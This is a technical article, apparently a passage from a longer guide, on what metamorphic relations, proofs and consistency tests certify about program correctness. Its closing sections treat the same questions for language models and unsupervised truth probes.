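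*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises how Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld solved this by adding a *neighbour test*, which checks f(z + 1) = f(z) + 1 at random inputs z. The program based on 2x fails it almost everywhere, since its output usually rises by 2. The neighbour test alone has the weakness described above, but the additivity test compensates for this. The neighbour test then only has to distinguish between additive functions, any two of which differ on most inputs.

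Devadas and Rubinfeld use a reference value in a similar way to test a program P that multiplies n-bit numbers by a constant b. Computing b × 2ⁿ is easy, because it only means writing n zeros after b in binary. Their algorithm chooses random numbers x and checks that

P(x) + P(2ⁿ − x) = b × 2ⁿ

The test also splits random numbers into two parts and checks additivity, with a correction for wraparound. To detect, with probability at least 3/4, a program that is wrong for at least one input in eight, it needs 96 checks against the known value and about 1,200 additivity checks, however large n is. A second version is not given b but takes it from the program's output for 2ⁿ, so it accepts any linear function.

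An extension of the method to lists of several numbers requires the tester to know the correct output when every number in the list is 2ⁿ. This one value cannot identify the intended function, because for pairs of numbers, x + y and 2x are both additive and both equal 2 × 2ⁿ when x = y = 2ⁿ. To distinguish all the additive functions of two numbers, a tester needs at least two values, such as the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

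A program that is correct for most inputs can be used to compute the right answer for the rest. To find f(x), a *self-corrector* chooses a random number r, runs the program on r and x − r, and adds the outputs. If the program is right for at least four-fifths of the inputs, both outputs are right at least three-fifths of the time. Repeating this with different values of r and taking the most common sum gives the correct answer with high probability, even if the program always fails on x.

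The guarantee depends on a high pass rate. *A General Framework for Low Soundness Homomorphism Testing* (Mittal and Roy, 2025) reports that a pass rate above 7/9 implies closeness to some homomorphism for any finite groups, but that this can fail completely at 7/9. An example is the function that divides by 3 and rounds to the nearest whole number, where inputs wrap around after 729 values and outputs after 243. Each input is a multiple of 3 plus a remainder of −1, 0 or 1. Applying the function to two inputs and adding the results gives the same answer as applying it to their sum, except when both remainders are 1 or both are −1. These are two of the nine possible combinations, so the function passes 7/9 of the tests. Yet no homomorphism agrees with it on more than three of the 729 inputs.

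Researchers call an equation *robust* if any function that satisfies it for most inputs must be close to one that satisfies it for all inputs. *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (1996) made this idea precise, gave robust equations for polynomials, and used them to derive simple tests for programs that compute polynomials. *Testing Properties of Functions on Finite Groups* (2015) notes that Rubinfeld found a condition under which a fixed number of runs is enough to test functions defined by other equations. A sufficient set of relations that isn't robust may still be useful in a proof, but passing random tests of those relations does not show that a program is right for most inputs.

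### Checks that confirm a single output

For some tasks, a tester can decide whether one output is correct without running the program again. For example, a sorting program's output is correct exactly when the numbers are in order and each number appears as often in the output as in the input. Neither condition is enough by itself, because a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first, and one that returned the input unchanged would satisfy the second.

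These conditions form a test oracle for sorting. If an output meets both, it is correct for the input tested, though other inputs could still produce wrong outputs. No invariance relation can establish that an output is correct without a reference value. If the program sorts records by one field, such as a person's age, the two conditions may allow several outputs, because people of the same age can appear in any order. The tester then has to decide whether all of those outputs are acceptable.

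Checking the whole output takes time. *Spot-Checkers*, by Ergun, Kannan and Kumar, describes tests for sorting and other tasks that are faster because they examine only a small part of the input and output, but that give a weaker guarantee. Choosing what to examine takes care. If a program returns the numbers from 501 to 1,000 followed by those from 1 to 500, only one of the 999 neighbouring pairs is out of order, so checking a few random pairs of neighbours would probably miss the fault.

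Matrix multiplication has a complete check that is much cheaper than repeating the calculation. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised it in the 1970s. Suppose a program returns C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The tester chooses a list r of n random zeros and ones and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr

Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes about n² steps, while multiplying two matrices the usual way takes about n³. If C is correct, the two sides are always equal.

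For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program returns 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), the left side is (41, 93) and the right side is (41, 94), which exposes the fault. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), so the test misses it. The test detects this fault whenever the second number in r is 1.

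Any wrong matrix fails the test for at least half the possible choices of r. If C has a wrong entry in some column, switching the corresponding entry of r between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so they can be equal for at most one of those values. Twenty independent choices of r therefore miss a wrong output less than once in a million times. This test checks the output the user received, whereas the additivity test estimates how often a program is right.

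### When a sufficient set amounts to a second program

Any set of requirements that only f satisfies is a definition of f, so one can object that a tester who writes such a set has written the program again. This is true of several examples above. The two lines for f([ ]) and f(xs ++ [a]) are a working program for reversing a list. The two relations for union describe an algorithm that inserts every entry of the first tree into the second.

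Writing the function twice costs more, but shared mistakes are the more serious problem. Hughes warns against replicating the program in a test, because any misunderstanding behind the program could easily carry over. The shortest-path program that returned the length of the longest road gives a clear example. A sufficient relation for distances from town A, when every road has a positive length, is that A is at distance 0 from itself, and that every other town C satisfies

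distance to C = smallest value of (distance to a neighbour of C + length of the road from there to C)

On a map with roads A–B of length 3, B–C of length 4 and A–C of length 9, the faulty program returns distances from A of 3 for B and 4 for C. The relation requires 7 for C, the smaller of 3 + 4 and 0 + 9, so the program fails. But this relation is almost the same as the step Dijkstra's algorithm performs. A programmer who took the maximum instead of the sum in the program could easily make the same mistake in the test, which would then require 4.

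The objection is weaker when the relations describe a different calculation from the one in the program. A sine program might add up the terms of a series, and someone who mistyped a coefficient in the series would have no reason to make a matching mistake in the triple-angle formula. Similarly, the check for sorted lists does not use a sorting method.

The theory of self-testing formally requires a difference of this kind. Warmbrand explains that the tester's own calculations must be faster than any correct program for f, not counting the time spent running the program under test. A tester that contained a hidden copy of a correct program would therefore be too slow. Devadas and Rubinfeld's test meets a version of this condition, because its own work grows only in proportion to the number of bits, and no known multiplication algorithm is that fast.

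A second definition can also be useful if it is much simpler than the program. Hughes recommends comparing the program with a simple model where one is available, but suggests metamorphic properties when the model would take a lot of work to build or would resemble the program so closely that both might contain the same faults.

Relations that fix a single function can fix the wrong one if they are based on a mistaken idea of what the user wants. When both trees contain the same key, Hughes's relations for union require the result to keep the value from the first tree. If a user expects the second tree's value to replace it, a program can satisfy the relations on every input and still be wrong for that user.

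To show that a set of relations is sufficient, one must also know enough about f to prove that no other function satisfies them. The proof takes a few lines for reversal, additive functions and the sine because each has a short mathematical definition. Nobody can define the task of identifying a person in a photograph precisely enough to begin such a proof.

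## What a proof or a completed test set certifies

A tester with only a partial specification can still be certain of some claims about a program. For example, a proof may show that the program satisfies a relation on every input, or a handful of tests may rule out every version of a particular mistake. These claims are narrower than correctness, and a small change in wording can make a true claim false.

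### Proving a relation for every input

*Semi-Proving* (Chen, Tse and Zhou, 2011) describes a way to prove that a program satisfies a metamorphic relation. It relies on *symbolic execution*, which runs a program on letters instead of numbers. At a decision such as "is b less than c?", the analysis follows both branches and records the condition for each. Every complete path then has an output written in terms of the letters and a *path condition*, which describes the inputs that lead to that path.

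The method analyses the program on the source input and again on the follow-up input, and pairs every path from one run with every path from the other. A *constraint solver*, a program that checks whether several conditions can all be true, finds the pairs that some input could follow. If the outputs satisfy the relation for all of these pairs, the relation holds for every input. Otherwise, the solver produces a condition describing the inputs that violate the relation.

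Their main example is Med, a program that returns the median of three whole numbers after two or three comparisons. To prove that the order of the numbers never changes Med's output, it is enough to prove that neither swapping the first two nor swapping the last two changes it. The table shows Med's six paths for an input (a, b, c) and for the same input with its last two numbers swapped.

| Path | Condition for (a, b, c) | Output | Condition for (a, c, b) | Output |
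|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a < b < c | b | a < c < b | c |
| 2 | b ≤ a < c | a | c ≤ a < b | a |
| 3 | b < c ≤ a | c | c < b ≤ a | b |
| 4 | c ≤ b < a | b | b ≤ c < a | c |
| 5 | c < a ≤ b | a | b < a ≤ c | a |
| 6 | a ≤ c ≤ b | c | a ≤ b ≤ c | b |

Suppose a < b < c, so that Med returns b for (a, b, c). The swapped input can then follow only path 6, which also returns b. If b ≤ a < c, Med returns a for the original input. The swapped input can follow path 6 and return b only if a ≤ b, in which case a and b are equal and the outputs agree. Chen and colleagues proved the remaining cases and the other swap in the same way.

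They then deleted Med's last comparison and the assignment that depends on it. The program then returns c whenever b is at least as large as both other numbers. For three different numbers, it is right in five of the six possible orders, but it returns the smallest when c < a < b. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers generally regard a missing path like this as the hardest kind of fault to detect automatically.

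The analysis showed that the faulty program violates the relation whenever b < a < c. For example, it returns 1 for (1, 0, 2) and 0 for (1, 2, 0). A tester who chose (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1) would run the same two paths and get 1 both times. The solver covers every input that can follow a pair of paths, so finding the violation does not depend on which numbers a tester picks.

### The same proof for a wrong program

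Suppose a programmer misreads the task and writes a program that returns the largest of the three numbers. Semi-proving would establish both swap relations for this program too, because the largest number does not depend on the order either.

The proof certifies that the program returns the same output whatever the order of its three input numbers. The wrong program also has this property, so calling the result "a proof that Med handles every input correctly" would overstate it.

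Chen and colleagues reach that stronger conclusion with just one more symbolic test. They run Med on (x, y, z), where x ≤ z ≤ y, and it returns z, which is the correct median. Any three numbers can be put in this order. Doing so doesn't change their median, and the proof shows that it doesn't change Med's output either, so Med is correct for every input. The program that returns the largest number returns y on this test, which is wrong whenever y is greater than z.

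The symmetry relations and the output for that one ordering form a sufficient set. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one could check all six outputs in the table for such a short program. With symmetry, someone has to judge only one output instead of six, which would be more valuable in a program whose outputs are hard to judge.

They apply the same idea to a program that estimates the area under a curve between a and b by dividing it into v strips. They prove that the program satisfies three relations:

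- Adding a constant c to the curve adds c × |b − a| to the area.
- The area for the sum of two curves is the sum of their areas.
- Multiplying the curve by a constant multiplies the area by that constant.

A few numerical tests can then cover infinitely many curves. On the interval from 0 to 2 with two strips, the program's method, the trapezoidal rule, gives 2 for the curve x and 3 for the curve x². If the program returns these values, it must return 5 × 3 − 3 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 17 for 5x² − 3x + 4, which is also what the rule gives. The program is therefore right for every quadratic on this interval with two strips. The tests do not show whether it is right for x³, or for x² between 0 and 3.

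The numerical tests are essential because a program that multiplies the height of the curve at a by the width |b − a| also satisfies all three relations. For the curve y = x between 0 and 2, that program returns 0, but the correct area is 2.

### The code and inputs that a proof covers

Symbolic execution cannot always cover every path, because loops can produce too many paths to analyse and some path conditions are too complicated for a solver. Testers can then limit the search or choose particular paths. A successful result establishes the relation only for inputs that follow the paths analysed.

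Chen and colleagues tried the method on `replace`, a 563-line program that searches text for a pattern and substitutes other text. They checked 32 versions with planted faults against four relations, using symbolic characters in fixed-length strings. The analysis exposed 30 of the faulty versions, although one of these crashed before producing two outputs to compare. The relation that exposed the fewest faults exposed eight, including two that the other three relations did not expose.

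The two remaining versions show different limits. One accepted an empty search pattern that it should have rejected, and none of the four relations concerned such inputs. The other had a fault in the function that reads from the keyboard. The experimenters had replaced this function with one that supplied symbolic input, so the program they analysed no longer contained the faulty code. Even a complete proof of all four relations for the modified program would not have covered the faulty code.

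A proof can also omit a condition that the relation needs. Chen and colleagues give the example

(a/b) × (b/c) = a/c

which makes sense only if b and c are not zero. If the division program does not check for a zero divisor, some symbolic tools may "prove" the relation without warning the user that b must not be zero. They therefore recommend combining semi-proving with checks for problems such as numerical overflow.

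### Ruling out one kind of mistake

A tester can also try to show that a program does not contain a particular kind of fault. Morell developed this approach, called fault-based testing, but his method needed an oracle. In *Fault-Based Testing in the Absence of an Oracle*, Chen, Tse and Zhou (2001) replaced the oracle with a metamorphic relation.

Their introductory program computes 2xy + 6 by calculating xy + 3 and doubling it. A valid relation is

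f(x, y) + f(−x, y) = 12

They replace the 3 with an unknown constant F to find out whether a wrong constant could have passed. The output is then 60 + 2F for the input (5, 6) and −60 + 2F for (−5, 6). These add up to 4F, and the relation holds only if F is 3, so the two runs rule out every other constant.

They have not ruled out mistakes elsewhere in the same line. If the programmer had written x + 3 instead of xy + 3, the outputs would be 2x + 6 and −2x + 6. These add up to 12 for every x, although the program ignores y.

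A longer example is the Power program, which computes aᵇ. When b is a positive whole number, the program multiplies a by itself. For other values of b except 0, it uses the formula e^(b ln a), with the logarithm calculated from the series

ln a = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − …, where x = a − 1

One statement stores the first term, x. Chen and colleagues used the relation aᵇ × aᵇ = (a × a)ᵇ to ask whether that statement could store a constant F instead.

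With F in place of the first term, the program's logarithm of a is ln a − (a − 1) + F, and its logarithm of a² is 2 ln a − (a² − 1) + F. The relation requires twice the program's logarithm of a to equal its logarithm of a²:

2(ln a − (a − 1) + F) = 2 ln a − (a² − 1) + F

Solving this gives F = −(a − 1)². Chen and colleagues found that F had to be −0.04 when a = 0.8 and −0.49 when a = 0.3, with a small allowance for rounding in each case. No constant meets both conditions, so the four runs rule out every constant in that position.

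The exact claim is that no constant could replace x in that statement, with the rest of the program unchanged, and pass both checks. It is stronger in one way than a mutation score, which covers only a finite list of mutants. It is also very narrow. Suppose the programmer made a mistake in the final step and wrote e^(2b ln a). The program would then return a²ᵇ, and

a²ᵇ × a²ᵇ = (a × a)²ᵇ

so it would pass the relation for every a and b that use this formula. For a = 0.8 and b = 2.1 it would return about 0.39 instead of 0.63. The relation a^1.5 × a^1.5 = a³ would expose this mistake, because the program calculates a³ by multiplication and never uses the faulty formula for it.

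Chen and colleagues describe a similar limit in a program that computes eˣ as a series, multiplying each term by x and dividing by a counter to get the next. The relation eˣ × eˣ = e²ˣ rules out using x² in place of x, because the program would then compute e^(x²), whose square is e^(2x²), while doubling the input gives e^(4x²). But the relation cannot rule out Fx in place of x, because e^(Fx) satisfies it for every constant F. They say that ruling out Fx would require another property of the function. A reference value for x = 1 is enough, since e^F equals e only when F is 1.

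### Detecting every fault on a list

Testing a slow scientific simulation with dozens of relations can take a long time, so testers may want to keep only the relations they need. In the preprint *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest *complete* set of relations. They call a set complete if it detects every mutant on a given list that at least one of the available relations detects.

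The table applies this idea to four mutants of the median program, each with a different change to its final statement. The swap relations require the output to stay the same, and adding 1 to every input should add 1 to the output.

| Mutant | Swap the first two inputs | Swap the last two inputs | Add 1 to every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first number | detects | misses | misses |
| Returns the second number | detects | detects | misses |
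| Returns twice the median | misses | misses | detects |
| Returns the median plus 7 | misses | misses | misses |

The smallest complete set contains two relations, swapping the first two inputs and adding 1 to every input. Together they detect the first three mutants. No relation detects the mutant that returns the median plus 7. Li and colleagues exclude such mutants from the completeness requirement and report them separately as gaps.

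A program that passes the complete set on the same inputs cannot be any of the three detectable mutants, but it could still be wrong in many other ways. It could return the largest number, or it could return the third number, since swapping the first two inputs does not change that output. The relation that swaps the last two inputs would have detected the second fault, but the tester dropped it because it detected no additional mutants on the list.

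Finding the smallest complete set is equivalent to *set cover*, the problem of choosing the fewest groups of items that together contain every item. Here the items are the detectable mutants, and each relation corresponds to the group of mutants it detects. Set cover is *NP-hard*, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

A simple approximation is to keep adding the relation that detects the most remaining mutants. For q mutants, this uses at most 1 + ln q times the smallest possible number of relations, which is about 5.6 times for 100 mutants.

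Testers may also shorten the list by sorting mutants into classes and keeping one representative of each, but a test that detects the representative can miss other mutants in its class. All four mutants in the table change the final statement, so a tester might treat them as one class and keep only the mutant that returns the first number. Swapping the first two inputs detects that mutant but misses the one that returns twice the median.

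Li and colleagues prove that this shortcut is safe exactly when every detectable mutant left off the list has a representative, and every relation that detects the representative also detects the omitted mutant. The mutant that returns the first number can represent the mutant that returns the second, because the only relation that detects the first mutant also detects the second. The second mutant cannot represent the first, because the relation that swaps the last two inputs detects the second but not the first.

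If the condition fails, the shorter list can understate the number of relations needed by any amount. Suppose a class contains 20 mutants and no relation detects more than one of them. One relation is enough to detect the representative, but detecting all the mutants takes 20.

In tests on OpenBLAS, a library for numerical linear algebra, it took five relations to detect seven mutants, and no relation detected the eighth mutant. Li and colleagues also examined ten cases with labelled fault classes from several kinds of scientific software. Two cases satisfied the condition for using representatives and seven failed it. The researchers did not count the tenth as evidence either way. They chose these cases to show that both outcomes occur, so the counts do not show how often a tester should expect each.

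### When the requirement is itself relational

Sometimes the user's requirement is itself a relation between outputs, so proving that relation proves the requirement. An election program, for example, must return the same result whatever order it reads the ballots in. If two orderings of the same ballots give different results, the program has violated the requirement, and the tester can tell this without knowing which result is correct.

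Computer security has a requirement of this kind called *non-interference*. Two runs with the same public inputs must produce the same public outputs, even when their secret inputs differ. A payroll program, for example, might keep salaries secret but publish the number of employees. Semi-proving could in principle establish non-interference by running the program on two symbolic salary lists of the same length and showing that both runs always publish the same number.

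A program that publishes 0 for every payroll also satisfies non-interference, because its output reveals nothing about anyone's salary, but it doesn't report how many people work there. A program that publishes twice the correct number is just as secure, and its output is also wrong.

Suppose a lender requires its program to make the same decision about any two applicants whose records differ only in their sex. This requirement is a metamorphic relation, and a program that refuses every application satisfies it for all possible pairs. If the lender's policy is to approve anyone whose income is at least three times the repayments, that program is wrong about every applicant who qualifies. Showing that a program follows the policy requires separate evidence, such as tests on applicants for whom the lender already knows the correct decision.

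A relational requirement can even conflict with the task. A login program has to accept the correct password and refuse others. If the stored password is a secret input and the typed password is a public one, changing only the stored password can change the response from "accepted" to "refused", so every working login program violates non-interference. A program that refuses every attempt satisfies it. The designer has to allow the program to reveal whether the two passwords match, and prove that it reveals nothing more.

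How much protection a proof provides also depends on the wording of the requirement. If the payroll program takes longer to process high salaries, someone could learn about them by timing it, even though the published number never changes. The proof covers timing only if the requirement counts running time as a public output. Similarly, the lender's program could refuse all part-time workers and still treat applicants who differ only in sex the same way, even if most part-time applicants were women. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the lender means by equal treatment, which comparing such applicants cannot settle.

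### What each certificate supports

The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of evidence supports, assuming that the relations are valid and any proof is sound.

| Certificate | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The program passed tests of a relation | The tested outputs satisfy the relation, within the permitted tolerance | Untested inputs, and wrong outputs that satisfy the relation |
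| A proof of a relation for selected paths | The relation holds for every input that follows those paths | Inputs that follow other paths, and whether any output is correct |
| A proof of a relation for all paths | The analysed code satisfies the relation for every input that meets the stated conditions | Whether any output is correct, and faults in code outside the analysis |
| A proof of a sufficient set, such as Med's symmetry and its output for one ordering | The program computes the specified function for every input | Whether the specified function is what the user wants |
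| Exclusion of a named fault, such as a constant in one statement of the Power program | No fault of that form, with the rest of the program unchanged, could pass the checks | Every other kind of fault, including others in the same statement |
| A complete set of relations for a list of mutants | The set detects every listed mutant that any available relation detects on the inputs used | Mutants that no relation detects, and faults not on the list |
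| A proof of a relational requirement, such as non-interference | The program meets that requirement for every input covered by the proof | Whether the program does anything useful, and whether the requirement includes everything the user cares about |

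## What consistency tests show about learned models

A *learned model* is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure fitted to data. Many learned models do tasks that nobody can define precisely, such as deciding whether a message is abusive. The usual oracle is a *label*, a reference value from a person who read the input. People produce labels one at a time, but a relation such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer" applies to any text a tester can collect. Relations are therefore attractive where labels are scarce, but a learned model can satisfy them and still be wrong, as an ordinary program can.

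### A classifier that ignores its input

A classifier that labels every message "harmless" never changes its answer when a tester paraphrases a message, so it scores 100 per cent for invariance. If 900 of 1,000 messages are harmless and the other 100 are abusive, its accuracy is 90 per cent, even though it finds none of the abusive messages.

A second classifier finds 80 of the abusive messages and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 94 per cent. If its answer changes for 5 per cent of paraphrases, it scores 95 per cent for invariance. A tester who compared the two classifiers on consistency alone would choose the first, which is useless. Their accuracy scores also give little sign of the difference, because they are only four points apart. Counting the abusive messages separately shows it clearly, since the first classifier finds none of them and the second finds 80 per cent.

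When a task has two possible answers and the invariance relation is valid, exactly one answer in each violating pair is wrong, so the proportion of violations gives a lower limit on the error rate. If 5 of 100 pairs violate the relation, at least 5 of the 200 answers are wrong, an error rate of at least 2.5 per cent. There is no upper limit, because a pair with two wrong answers passes. For the constant classifier, the lower limit is zero, but the actual error rate is 10 per cent.

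### Passes and wrong answers in three language models

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how often a pass accompanies a wrong answer. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them, and tested three models: GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The models did four tasks:

- answering questions about a passage
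- natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither
- sentiment analysis, which means judging how positive or negative a text is
- relation extraction, which means naming the relationship between two things mentioned in a text

Most of the relations required the same answer after a change such as a typing error or an added irrelevant sentence. Others required a different answer, for example after the tester added a negation. The experimenters ran 561,267 test groups, each with a source input and one or more follow-up inputs.

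The datasets were chosen because their source inputs already had labels, so each test result could be compared with the correctness of the source answer.

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The models satisfied the relation in about 80 per cent of groups, but the source answer was wrong in about a third of those (27 per cent of all groups). In total, the source answer was wrong in about 37 per cent of groups, and the models violated the relation in roughly a quarter of those (10 per cent of all groups).

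These percentages are approximate. Weighting each task's results by its number of groups changes the four figures to about 56, 25, 12 and 8 per cent. With that weighting, 31 per cent of passes have a wrong answer, and the tests flag 24 per cent of wrong answers.

Cho and colleagues suggest that a wrong source answer often leads to a similarly wrong follow-up answer, so the two still agree. If a model misunderstands a sentence, correcting the capital letters or adding a space is unlikely to help it.

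The next table separates the results by task and model. The last two columns come from rounded percentages, so they could be out by a point or two.

| | Relation violated | Source answers wrong | Source answers wrong among passes | Wrong source answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 12% | 24% | 24% | 13% |
| Natural language inference | 17% | 29% | 28% | 21% |
| Sentiment analysis | 25% | 18% | 18% | 28% |
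| Relation extraction | 32% | 87% | 86% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 14% | 26% | 25% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 18% | 36% | 35% | 22% |
| Hermes 2 | 21% | 36% | 34% | 28% |

Within each task, source answers were wrong almost as often in the groups that passed as in all groups. A tester who already knew that 24 per cent of a model's answers to questions were wrong would have learned almost nothing about whether a particular answer was correct from seeing it pass. A valid violation was more informative, although the wrong answer could be the follow-up rather than the source.

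GPT-4 had the fewest wrong source answers and the fewest violations, but the relations flagged a smaller share of its errors than of the other models' errors. Llama 3 and Hermes 2 were wrong equally often according to the labels, but Hermes 2 violated the relations more, so ranking the two by consistency would have wrongly suggested that Llama 3 was more accurate.

Violation rates also varied widely between relations. One relation requires only that, if text A implies text B and B implies text C, the model not report a contradiction between A and C. The models almost never violated it, although about 27 per cent of the source answers were wrong. At the other extreme, they violated one relation in 80 per cent of groups. It requires that swapping two things with an asymmetrical relationship, such as parent and child, produce the opposite relationship.

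### How far to trust these percentages

Some answers the study counted as wrong were probably right. In relation extraction, the experimenters compared each answer with one reference label, but several answers can be correct. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the writer of "Space Oddity". This helps explain why 87 per cent of source answers in that task counted as wrong.

Without relation extraction, and with the other tasks weighted by size, about 25 per cent of passes came with a wrong answer, and the relations flagged about 18 per cent of wrong answers. Excluding that task makes the passes look better but the detection rate look worse.

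Question answering has a milder version of the same problem. The experimenters used a language model to measure how similar two answers were in meaning, and it sometimes rated different wordings of "unknown" as not equivalent. Natural language inference avoids this because it has only three possible answers, which a program can compare exactly. Its results are therefore easier to interpret, and the source answer was still wrong in 28 per cent of passes.

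Many violations were also false alarms. Cho and colleagues inspected more than 900 and judged that 62 per cent revealed real faults. False alarms most often occurred because a transformation changed the input too much or too little. One transformation, meant to misspell a word, changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" An ordinary relation such as x² = (−x)² avoids this problem because a program can carry out the transformation exactly.

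Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a single result may not be repeatable. The experimenters ran 99,099 of the violating groups nine more times. About 62 per cent violated the relation in at least six of the ten runs, and 28 per cent did so in all ten. They did not rerun the groups that had passed, so they could not estimate how many of those would have failed on another attempt.

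All three models are several generations old, so the percentages are not estimates for current ones. Cho and colleagues recommend repeating the work on models with stronger reasoning. A more accurate model would make fewer errors, but the GPT-4 figures suggest that relations might not detect a larger share of those that remain.

### Training a model to be consistent

Few developers would deliberately build a constant classifier, but training makes one much more likely. Training adjusts a model's numbers to reduce a *loss*, which measures how far the outputs are from meeting some objective. If the loss counts only disagreements between the answers to a message and its paraphrase, a constant classifier has a loss of zero, and training may well produce one.

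Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, where they trained a classifier using a relation instead of labels. A language model that learns to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, even if it also contains information about what is true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, looks for that information in the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text.

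The method turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". The language model processes both. A *probe*, which is a small classifier, then uses the model's activations to give each statement a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Before training the probe, the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from those of each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No". This makes it harder for the probe to succeed by detecting only the final word.

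Exactly one of the two statements is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The first part of the loss penalises any departure from this:

consistency = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]²

Changing "Yes" to "No" should change the probability from p to 1 − p, which is an equivariance relation. The fixed point of that change is 0.5, so a probe that returns 0.5 for every statement has a consistency loss of zero, whatever the questions are.

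Burns and colleagues remove this solution by adding a second part:

confidence = [the smaller of p₊ and p₋]²

The total is low only if the probe gives one of the statements a probability near 0 and the other a probability near 1.

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
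| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The confidence term is not enough by itself, because a probe that calls every statement false satisfies it perfectly (second row). The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the loss cannot determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy under both readings and reported the higher figure, which requires labels. They also describe a way of deciding between the readings that, in principle, needs no labels.

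The experimenters tested six language models on ten datasets. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the datasets, the probe's average accuracy was 71.2 per cent. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7 per cent. When the experimenters put incorrectly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

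### Arbitrary answers with a perfect loss

These results show that the probe often finds something related to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss is not the reason. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Let the probe return

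p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h

The probe answers "Yes" (h = 1) to every question with an even number of letters and "No" (h = 0) to every other question. Its consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so its confidence loss is zero too, and no probe can have a lower loss.

For n questions, there are 2ⁿ possible choices of h, and all of them achieve a perfect loss. The two statements made from each question form a separate orbit, so the relation allows either answer to each question. The confidence term rules out the constant 0.5 but still allows all 2ⁿ choices.

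A second theorem covers probes with imperfect loss, using a corrected version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities alike. Replacing p₊ and p₋ with 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋ for selected questions reverses the answers to those questions and leaves this loss unchanged. One can therefore turn any probe into another with the same loss and any desired pattern of answers.

The theorems show that such classifiers exist, but they don't show that training would find them. For example, a probe that takes one weighted sum of the activations may be unable to compute whether a question has an even number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this and tested what probes learn in practice.

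In one experiment, either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of prompts asking whether a film review was positive. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Many had instead learned to separate the two words, some perfectly. Whether a probe learned to distinguish the reviews or the added words depended on its random starting values.

A more realistic version inserted the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes gave consistent but wrong answers, predicting her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might have detected only whether the word for her opinion matched the word at the end of the statement, without representing her opinion.

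The consistency term may also contribute little when the method works. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the direction in which data varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations, with no consistency loss, and reached 70.1 per cent accuracy, about one point below their own method. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods tended to give the same answers. Both seem to pick out the most prominent feature in the activations, which is sometimes truth.

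### Relations between the answers to different questions

Later methods also look for consistency between answers to different questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes Internal Coherence Maximization, which chooses labels for a whole dataset together. It scores a set of labels by how well a language model can predict each label from all the others. Labels that follow a single idea, such as mathematical correctness, should be easier to predict than a random mixture.

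Giving every example the same label also makes the labels easy to predict. Wen and colleagues therefore penalise logical contradictions. For example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem cannot both be true. As stated, this rule excludes labelling every answer true but allows labelling every answer false. A rule that exactly one of two opposite statements is true would exclude both labellings. For instance, "response A is better than response B" and "response B is better than response A" should receive opposite labels.

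Training on the method's labels worked as well as training on correct labels for judging mathematical solutions and recognising common misconceptions. The method could also tell which of two blog posts a man had written with about 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 60 per cent for people. The results were so close to those of training on correct labels that the researchers deleted the correct labels from their files and repeated the experiment to make sure none had leaked in.

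They also designed a task on which the method should fail. They imagined a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the language model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. Labels based on an ordinary idea of good poetry could be perfectly coherent, and the coherence score would not reveal that the user wanted something else.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why such methods can succeed even though coherence does not determine the answer. It treats coherence as a form of *regularisation*, a preference for some solutions over others when the available labels leave several possible. The preference comes from what the language model learned from its training text. On this account, choosing the most coherent answers uses no labels, but the full training process is only partly unsupervised. The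 preference helps when the intended answers are also the ones that come most naturally to the language model, as with correct mathematics but not with poems about the sun.

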